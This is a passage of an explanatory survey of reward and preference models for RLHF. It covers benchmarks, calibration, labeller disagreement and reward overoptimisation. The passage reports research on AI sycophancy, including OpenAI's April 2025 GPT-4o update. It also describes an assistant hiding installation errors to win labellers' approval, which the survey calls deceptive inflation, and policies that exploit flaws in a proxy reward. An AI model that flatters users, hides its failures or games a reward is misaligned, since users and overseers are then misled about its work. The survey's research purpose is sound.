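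*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by giving most prompts one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. A scalar model that ranks the right response above any one wrong response 90% of the time will rank it above all three only 73% of the time if its errors are independent. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots.

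The method of fixing the right answer depends on the subject:

- For factual questions, two language models have to agree on whether a response is accurate.
- For precise instructions, such as to answer without the letter "u", a program checks whether the response complies.
- For mathematics, the researchers took a majority vote over many solutions and then checked every item by hand.
- For "ties", such as naming a colour of the rainbow, they wrote several equally good answers. A model should score all of these above every wrong answer, with smaller gaps among the right answers than between right and wrong.

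Most labels in these benchmarks thus record whether a response is correct, safe or on topic. The main exception is PPE's votes, which record which response users preferred, whatever their reasons.

### The classes on the same tests

*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) collects scores for scalar models, trained judges and instructed judges on the same three benchmarks. Its own method gives an untrained judge a written procedure and a store of rubrics, checklists and tools, and the judge uses only those relevant to each comparison. RRM in the table is another trained judge that reasons before giving its verdict.

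| Class | Model | Parameters | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical explicit | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1) | 8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Numerical explicit | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Non-numerical explicit | RM-R1 | 32B | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
| Non-numerical explicit | RRM | 32B | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| Implicit, instructed judge | Qwen3.5 | 27B | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
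| Implicit, instructed judge | Qwen3.5 | 122B | 79.0 | 82.2 | 67.1 |
| Implicit, instructed judge | Qwen3.5 with Skill-RM | 27B | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

The best scalar model and the best instructed judge have almost the same average, 85.6 and 86.2, although the judge is more than three times as large and takes many more steps per comparison. The base model matters as much as the class of preference model. The two Skywork models are the same size but have different base models, and their averages differ by 7.5 points. The larger Qwen3.5 judge does worse than the smaller one, perhaps because only about 10 billion of its parameters are active for each token. More guidance doesn't always help. When Chen, Jiang and colleagues simply pasted the rubrics and other material into the 27-billion-parameter judge's prompt, its average fell from 83.9 to 81.0.

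The trained judges in the table are built on older language models than the instructed judges, which makes the classes look further apart than they are. *RM-OPD* (2026) offers a fairer comparison. Over 16 sets of test questions, an untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge averaged 66.3%, a version of RM-R1 trained from it averaged 71.2%, and the paper's own best judge reached 76.1%. On one set of safety comparisons, however, the untrained judge scored higher than RM-R1 (78.4% against 75.7%).

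Average scores also don't show which tasks each class of model does well. Malik and colleagues found that the leading Skywork model identified the on-topic response 98.4% of the time, compared with 80.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an instructed judge. In mathematics, Gemini scored 89.8% and the Skywork model 77.6%.

Scores can differ more between test protocols than between classes of model. A scalar model scores each response alone, while a judge often sees the candidates together. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts with each judge, one asking for the best of four responses and one asking for a separate rating of each, and reported the better result. Frick and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 with two standard judging prompts, and its accuracy on checkable mathematics was 86% with one and 63% with the other. Chen, Jiang and colleagues measured 56.1 for RM-R1 on JudgeBench, whereas Wang,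 Liu and colleagues reported 78.8, possibly for a different version. A lead of two or three points therefore means little unless the same team tested both models in the same way.

The table includes no rewards from DPO policies. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared these with scalar models in 2024, using 13-billion-parameter models and four preference datasets. The implicit reward was 2.0 to 5.3 points more accurate on RM-Bench with every dataset. Using the policy's probabilities without the reference model lowered accuracy to between 44.6% and 54.4%. The implicit reward's advantage seems to conflict with the finding that implicit rewards generalise poorly to new wording. This may be because half of the RM-Bench average comes from mathematics and code, where implicit models trained on chat did better than explicit ones. None of the models compared scored above 62.1%, so the result may not hold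 for stronger ones.

On the human votes in PPE, the models are much closer together. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists 70.6% for the Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2, 67.7% for GPT-4o as an instructed judge and 64.7% for the trained judge DeepSeek-GRM. Scores near 100% are unlikely here because voters disagree with one another.

A high score on these tests also does not guarantee a good ranking on a different task. Chen, Jiang and colleagues report results on IF-RewardBench, where models rank several responses by how well they follow instructions. The measure is Kendall correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the best scalar model in the table, got only 0.13, meaning it put about 57% of pairs in the right order. RRM got 0.07 and RM-R1 got 0.05. The plain Qwen3.5 judge with 27 billion parameters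 got 0.41, and Skill-RM got 0.52.

### Calibration

To check calibration on a benchmark with four responses per prompt, researchers first turn the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i\text{ is best})=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}e^{r_j}}$$

If a model gives four responses scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, its predicted chance that the first is the best is 53%. If a second model's scores are three times as large, its predicted chance is 91%. The two models choose the same response and so have the same accuracy, but they cannot both be well calibrated.

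The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the predictions into groups with similar probabilities, find the gap in each group between the average probability and the actual share that were right, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{share right}_b-\text{average probability}_b\big|$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. It gives 60 of them an average probability of 0.9, and 48 of those are right. It gives the other 40 an average probability of 0.6, and 24 of those are right. The gap between average probability and accuracy is 0.1 in the first group and zero in the second, so the error, which weights each gap by group size, is 0.06.

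In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to the reward models tested on RewardBench 2. Models with higher accuracy were usually better calibrated. The link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. They suggest this may be because a small slip in a proof or a word count makes the whole response wrong, so a model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether the model is right. They did not test whether better calibration leads to a better policy.

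A model's confidence can be useful even when its accuracy is moderate, because it indicates which judgements to check. The model of Wang, He and colleagues draws many possible scores for each response instead of giving one. When the scores for two responses overlap heavily, the comparison is uncertain. The model chose the more helpful response in 80.8% of all comparisons, and in 88.1% of those left after the researchers dropped the most uncertain 30%. A developer could send that 30% to human labellers. On a set of difficult knowledge questions, where the model had to pick the best of many answers, dropping the most uncertain cases raised accuracy only from 60.9% to 62.9%.

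### From accuracy to a trained policy

Developers mostly care about a preference model's accuracy because they expect a more accurate model to produce a better policy. Frick and colleagues tested this by having nine reward models that did well on RewardBench label responses to the same 8,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on each set of labels, and collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena users who compared the resulting models.

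The best policy reached an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model, a lead that corresponds to winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, with 340 billion parameters, did not improve the policy. Among these top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies.

Accuracy on the human votes in PPE predicted the outcome much better. The correlation reached 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model mainly by the categories of prompt where it was least accurate, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. There was almost no relation between how well a reward model ranked whole chatbots and how well the policy trained with it performed. The experiment covers only nine reward models, one starting policy and one training method.

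In a small test by Liu, Yao and colleagues, RM-Bench scores also correlated with the trained policies' results, at 0.55 compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, though neither correlation was statistically significant.

#### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues found that a benchmark can predict a reward model's performance well in one use and badly in another. They first tested 113 reward models in best-of-N sampling. A fixed language model, Tulu 3, wrote 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and other skills, and each reward model picked one. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the picks was 0.87.

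The RewardBench 2 paper used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 by reinforcement learning. Tulu 3 averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version, so above a modest level, extra accuracy made little difference.

The exceptions were reward models that differed from the policy. Some of those with the highest benchmark scores had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of Tulu 3, and they often failed to improve the policy, even though the two language models share a base model and differ only in their later training. Reward models also did worse if their training prompts came from a different source than the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap.

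A likely reason is that best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged, whereas in reinforcement learning the effects of the reward model's errors can build up over successive updates. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a leading reward model's training recipe to one's own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

#### Reward variance

A reward model can also be too even-handed to train with. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, the average squared distance between the scores of the policy's responses and their mean:

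$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score on prompt $x$. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on how far apart they are.

Suppose a policy gives a poor, a fair and a good response with equal probability, and two reward models score them:

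| | Poor | Fair | Good | Accuracy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | – | – |
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 100% | 0.00007 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 67% | 0.19 |

Reinforcement learning raises a response's probability in proportion to how far its score is above the average. After one update with a step size of 1 and no KL penalty, model A raises the probability of the good response from 33.3% to 33.4%, and average true quality from 0.600 to 0.601. Model B wrongly prefers the fair response, but it cuts the probability of the poor one to 27%, and average quality rises to 0.654. After enough updates without a penalty, A would do better, because its policy would end up always giving the good response, while B's would always give the fair one. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, A never catches up. Its best policy still gives the poor response 30% of the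 time and has an average quality of 0.63, compared with 0.82 for B.

Multiplying A's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example. Razin and colleagues therefore put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A model can still have low variance on that scale if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy usually writes, even if it separates responses the policy rarely writes, such as gibberish and prose. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$. A thousandfold cut in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long, however accurate the model is. For best-of-N, in contrast, a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice.

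To test the theory, they treated an existing reward model's scores as the true quality and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several other reward models. One of these was an artificial model that ranked every pair correctly but had its scores compressed into a narrow range.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
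| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Accurate, with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Source of true quality | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model, whose scores were squeezed into a narrow range, improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect models raised true quality faster than training on true quality did. Score variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass, and a measure combining variance with accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to demonstrate the effect. With longer training, the inaccurate models stopped improving the policy sooner, and in some runs the policy can get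 worse.

The table also shows that a fixed test set can be misleading. The model trained on other models' responses scores higher in the last column, which is the kind of accuracy most benchmarks measure, but it was worse at judging the policy it had to train.

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several different policies. The model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but not in true quality, because it was too often wrong. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy, so no single leaderboard order could be right for every policy.

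## How recorded choices differ from what people want

A preference model that predicted every label perfectly would still reproduce the labels' faults. Random slips by individual labellers matter least because they largely cancel out over many comparisons. Collecting more comparisons does not correct faults that many labellers share, or recover anything that a choice between two responses cannot express.

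### How often people agree

Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose theirs. Bai and colleagues (2022), who collected the HH-RLHF dataset for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as helpful. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following, four university-educated annotators judged each pair of responses.

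| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers with one another | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers with researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers who supplied training data | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers who did not | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |
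| *HREF* | Annotators with one another | 67.0% |

Agreement depends heavily on the pair being compared. In the summarisation project, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest.

These rates limit how accurate a preference model can be, but the limit can be higher than the agreement rate, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs. Suppose a share $p$ of labellers would choose the more popular response in a pair. Two labellers picked at random agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, while a model that always predicts the popular response is right with probability $p$. If every pair were equally contested, 72.6% agreement would mean that $p$ is 0.84, so a perfect model would score 84%. If labellers were instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, the agreement rate would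 be about the same, but no model could score above about 73%.

The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers who had supplied their training data, and 69.6% of other labellers' choices. The agreement rate alone is not enough to tell whether the models were at the limit of possible accuracy or more than ten points below it.

A model can also predict a group's view better than a typical member does. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 responses from AI assistants. Agreement between OpenAI's o3 and the workers' average score was 0.583, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between an individual worker and the average of the others was only 0.320.

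Asking several people about the same pair reduces random error. In the summarisation project, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs. Their attempts to filter out doubtful labels generally made the reward model less accurate.

### What choices reward besides quality

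Some of the gap between recorded choices and what people want comes from the instructions labellers receive. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about. A reward model that fitted the training labels perfectly would therefore have learned different priorities from the ones its developers later tested for.

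Length is the most familiar influence on choices. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, people preferred the larger policy's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, or roughly 65% after a correction for length. Length differences explained about a third of that policy's advantage over a model trained only to imitate human summaries. Part of the preference for longer summaries may be legitimate, since they can cover more of the post. In the HH-RLHF dataset, Oprea and Bâra found that features such as length had weak effects on their own and stronger effects in combination.

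A confident tone is harder to defend as a sign of quality. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of responses and another mark specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less.

They then instructed language models to answer either cautiously or with authority, hid those instructions from the crowdworkers, and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive responses. They also thought that cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers' own check found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. Good responses may sound more assertive, so the correlation does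 not prove that tone raised the quality ratings, but the missed errors show that tone affects even judgements of factual accuracy.

#### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used those comparisons to predict which response the human chose. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same dataset. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthful responses also had an advantage, but no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about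 six percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and asked crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, to choose between a reply that explained the error and one that convincingly endorsed it. The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. On the hardest ones, the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. The researchers had made this test severe by selecting each false reply from 4,096 candidates for its high score from another preference model.

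A response should agree with a user who is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated valid claims from invalid ones. A language model graded how much each response agreed with the user in HH-RLHF, in votes from Chatbot Arena, and in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed with the user more than the other response did, minus how often it agreed less.

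| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it comes from cases where agreement is appropriate. This weakens the simple explanation that sycophantic models learned from annotators who like flattery. But a preference model trained mostly on conversations where users are right may still learn that agreement is generally good. The last row also suggests that the preference depends on who is choosing. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, and when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter, they favoured the more agreeable answer by a wide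 margin. Bhattacharjee and colleagues caution that the three datasets differ in instructions and examples as well as annotators.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

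The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI had found these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes rate agreeable responses more highly. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI reported no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so it is unknown exactly how much they contributed.

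The tests before release did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch because users had responded well. The user trial measured thumbs ratings, choices between responses and patterns of use. The new reward relied on much the same kind of evidence, so the trial was unlikely to show that users' immediate approval was misleading.

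In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A thumbs-up records how a response seemed just after the user read it. If the response encouraged the user to quit a job, for example, they would rate it before seeing the consequences.

### What labellers cannot see

Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred responses with broken web links, which they could have caught with a single click. Search tools and trained critics can help catch such errors. The problem is worse when an AI system acts out of the labeller's sight, for example by running commands on a computer.

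Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when the labeller sees only part of what the system did. They assume that the labeller forms a belief about what happened and judges by the expected value:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid o(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

Here $s$ is what happened, $o(s)$ is the part the labeller sees, and $B$ is the probability the labeller gives to each possible course of events $s'$. $G$ is the true value of a course of events to the labeller, and $G_{\text{obs}}$ is the value the labels reflect.

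In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a working installation is worth 1 to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −2 because the user does not know to fix it. If a labeller who sees a log with no errors thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked, they value that log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4 and prefer it to a log with a visible error. When the installation failed in both cases, this preference rewards the assistant for hiding the error, which leaves the user worse off.

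Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the system raises the labeller's estimate above the true value. If a labeller instead tends to doubt work that went well, a system can gain by spending effort on proving that it did, for instance by filling the screen with needlessly detailed logs. They call this overjustification. They prove that, when the same events always look the same to the labeller, a policy that is optimal for such labels but not truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result already assumes unlimited data, so collecting more labels of the same kind does not help.

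Modelling the labeller's beliefs is a partial remedy. If developers knew that the labeller thinks a clean log means an 80% chance of success, they could treat the label as a judgement of that gamble and infer how much the labeller values each outcome. In some cases, the labels then determine everything that matters for training. In others, different sets of values would produce the same choices, and a policy trained on the wrong set could do arbitrarily badly. Small experiments supported the idea, but developers would need to know what labellers believe. The analysis also assumes that labellers weigh their beliefs sensibly, so real labels could be worse.

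### What happens when people want different things

Even careful, well-informed labels lose information when developers combine them. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer response A, 40% strongly prefer response B, and everyone always votes for the response they value more.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the 60% | 1 | 0 |
| Value to the 40% | 0 | 5 |
| Share of votes | 60% | 40% |
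| Average value | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The Bradley–Terry model fits these votes exactly, with a score gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$ in favour of A, even though B is worth more than three times as much as A on average. The votes would be the same if B were worth 500 to the minority.

Noise in the labels can carry information about how strongly people feel. If voters were less consistent and their choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, with the values in the table as scores, the 60% who prefer A would choose it only 73% of the time, because they hardly care which response they get. The 40% who prefer B would choose it more than 99% of the time, so B would win 56% of the votes.

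Researchers can also ask people how strong their preferences are. Bai and colleagues' interface recorded this, but they discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Even with such ratings, it is hard to know whether two people mean the same thing by "much better".

#### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the preference model's input, such as the labeller's identity or the instructions the labeller followed. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes, so most feedback favours leaving out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The trained chatbot mentions the grant less often, which is slightly better for most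 users and much worse for those who need it to afford college.

They prove that, if labellers compare every pair of responses equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}P(a\succ b)$$

This is the average probability that people prefer response $a$ to a response from the set $\mathcal{A}$. It is named after a voting rule that also ranks candidates by how they do against all the others, and the fitted scores share some of that rule's odd properties.

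Suppose everyone in the example also considers a third response, C. The 60% rank the responses A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. Response A beats each of the others 60% of the time. Response B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, an average of 70%. Adding C to the data moves B ahead of A, although nobody has changed their mind about those two. The 60% could exploit this by pretending to prefer C to B. B's average would then fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win again with 60%.

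#### Limits on the loss

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average value a method can lose by learning only from comparisons. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best available policy's average value to that of the policy the method finds. Choosing A in the first example gives a ratio of 2.0/0.6, or about 3.3.

Their analysis assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a factor $\kappa$ that sets how consistently they choose what they value more. Nash learning from human feedback, the method of Munos and colleagues that looks for a policy no other policy beats, has a distortion of about $\kappa/2$ when $\kappa$ is large, and no method can guarantee less. Ordinary RLHF does worse, with a distortion that can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ when training limits how far the policy may move from the reference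 model, and that has no upper limit if the pairs are not independent draws from one distribution. The guarantees weaken as people become more consistent, which fits the example, where consistent votes hid the minority's strong preference. Nash learning would still choose A there because A wins most votes. It therefore limits the loss but doesn't remove it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies such guarantees for groups.

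#### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores for each response, as Wang, He and colleagues later did. Developers can take a wide distribution as a sign that something outside the model's input is affecting the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some labellers chose the more helpful response and others judged harmlessness. The model's input did not include which group each label came from, but its uncertainty was higher where the two goals conflicted.

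Developers can then penalise responses with a wide range of scores. For example, a response to a dangerous request might score 4 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, while a refusal might score −1 and 1. Both average zero, but a cautious rule that uses the lower score picks the refusal. In the experiments, this kind of caution greatly reduced how often the model preferred responses elicited by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. Caution is less suited to matters of taste, because if half of users love jokes and half hate them, a cautious rule gives everyone a dull answer.

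### Models of individual preferences

A preference model that has information about the user does not have to average people's tastes. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, provide some evidence that this is feasible. They had GPT-4o suggest reasons for 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena. This produced 4,469 distinct preferences, and 21 categories covered more than 89% of them. Clarity came up in 48% of choices, thoroughness in 39% and conciseness in 15%. When 50 people read some of the same comparisons and picked the likely reasons, they chose "other" only 8% of the time.

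Nobody asked the original voters for their reasons, and the categories are broad. The list includes both thoroughness and conciseness, so two people can care about the same 21 things and still want opposite answers. The result suggests that a model might describe a person with a fairly short list of weights, but we would still need a way to find those weights.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models predict what individuals want. The benchmark has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. A language model wrote one response that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. For meeting the user's needs, human annotators gave the responses that followed the list at least 4.8 out of 5 and the others no more than 1.5. Both kinds scored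 above 4 for accuracy, relevance and general helpfulness.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the right response 72.4% to 75.9% of the time, depending on the subject. The 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the scalar model that did well on general benchmarks, scored 66.6% to 71.9%. The models received no personal information in the main test, so these figures measure how far a user's wishes coincide with what people usually like, not how well models use personal information. The rejected responses were also slightly worse in general, which may have helped the models.

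Adding up to ten of the user's earlier posts to the input made reward models less accurate. The models had been trained only on prompts and responses, and the posts were about other questions. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to infer from the posts a list of what the user would want from the new answer. Adding this list to the input usually restored accuracy and often raised it above the level reached with no information about the user. With a list of what the user actually wanted, accuracy was nearly perfect. It therefore seems much harder to work out what a person wants than to judge whether a response provides it.

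Personalisation can also make sycophancy worse. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 language models a profile of the user just before a question designed to invite agreement, inappropriate agreement rose by seven percentage points. These models were answering questions rather than scoring responses, but a preference model trained on one person's preferences could reward the same behaviour.

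### Whether preferences are the right target

Calling a label wrong implies a standard that it fails to meet. One candidate is people's informed preferences, meaning what they would choose if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. On this view, a labeller who picks a flattering falsehood has made a mistake by their own standards, and the remedy is better information. Also on this view, the people affected decide what is good, instead of developers. The summarisation project provides some support for it, because researchers there agreed on at most about 80% of comparisons when working separately, but on about 95% after discussing them.

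*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that AI systems should be aligned with the preferences of one or more people. It proposes that a system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that all stakeholders should negotiate those standards.

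The two views differ most when better information would not change what the user wants. Suppose a user asks an assistant to confirm that they were right to cut off their brother. The user may know all the facts and still prefer unqualified support. A standard for assistants might require the reply to mention how the brother could see it, as a good mediator would.

Defenders of informed preferences can reply that the brother's preferences count too, and that the user may have a deeper wish to be fair. They can also ask where the standards come from. If stakeholders negotiate the standards, what each will accept depends on what each prefers, so they still have to decide how to weigh a majority's mild preferences against a minority's strong ones.

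The best answer from the other side is that negotiating a rule differs from counting votes on responses. People negotiating a rule can give reasons, and can agree to protect a claim that most of them do not share. Customers who would skip the paragraph about the Pell Grant might still accept a rule that a college adviser must mention it. Counting everyone's preferences requires a common scale for how strong they are, which comparisons do not provide.

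The choice of target changes what a preference model should learn from disagreement between labellers. If the target is informed preferences, a split among well-informed labellers may reflect real differences between people, which the model should preserve. If the target is a standard, the standard is probably unclear or some labellers misapplied it. Developers already mix the two targets. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, while thumbs-up ratings record what users liked. When the two conflicted in April 2025, OpenAI first followed users' approval and then reversed its decision.

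## What happens when a policy is optimised against the proxy

A proxy that agrees with people most of the time can still lead a policy to produce responses they would not prefer. Optimisation favours the responses that the proxy scores highest, and some of those score high only because the proxy overrates them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible responses to one prompt.

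| Response | Starting probability | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score is 60% true value and 40% a spurious feature, on which C gets the maximum score. If we draw two different responses from the starting policy, the proxy orders them correctly 92% of the time, because nearly all such pairs compare A with B.

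The best policy for the usual RLHF objective multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{s\,r}$, where $r$ is the proxy score and $s = 1/\beta$ is the strength of optimisation. Gans gives the average true value at the start and in the limit, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

| Strength | KL divergence | Probability of C | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
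| 0 | 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.61 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| Unlimited | 3.91 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

At first, optimisation mostly replaces B with A, a pair that the proxy ranks correctly. Once B has almost disappeared, the policy can raise its score only by replacing A with C, a pair that the proxy ranks incorrectly. The average proxy score rises in every row, so a developer who watched only that number would never see the decline.

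Best-of-N sampling has the same problem. The average true value falls from 0.84 with 4 samples to 0.54 with 64, because 64 samples nearly always include at least one C. Gans proves that if the proxy score equalled the true value, no amount of optimisation would lower the average.

### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in language models. Having people judge quality throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues in place of human judges. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels and optimised a policy against each proxy. They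 could measure the policy's "true" quality at any point by scoring its responses with the gold model.

The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Two formulas described the gold score well, one for each method of optimisation. In both, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

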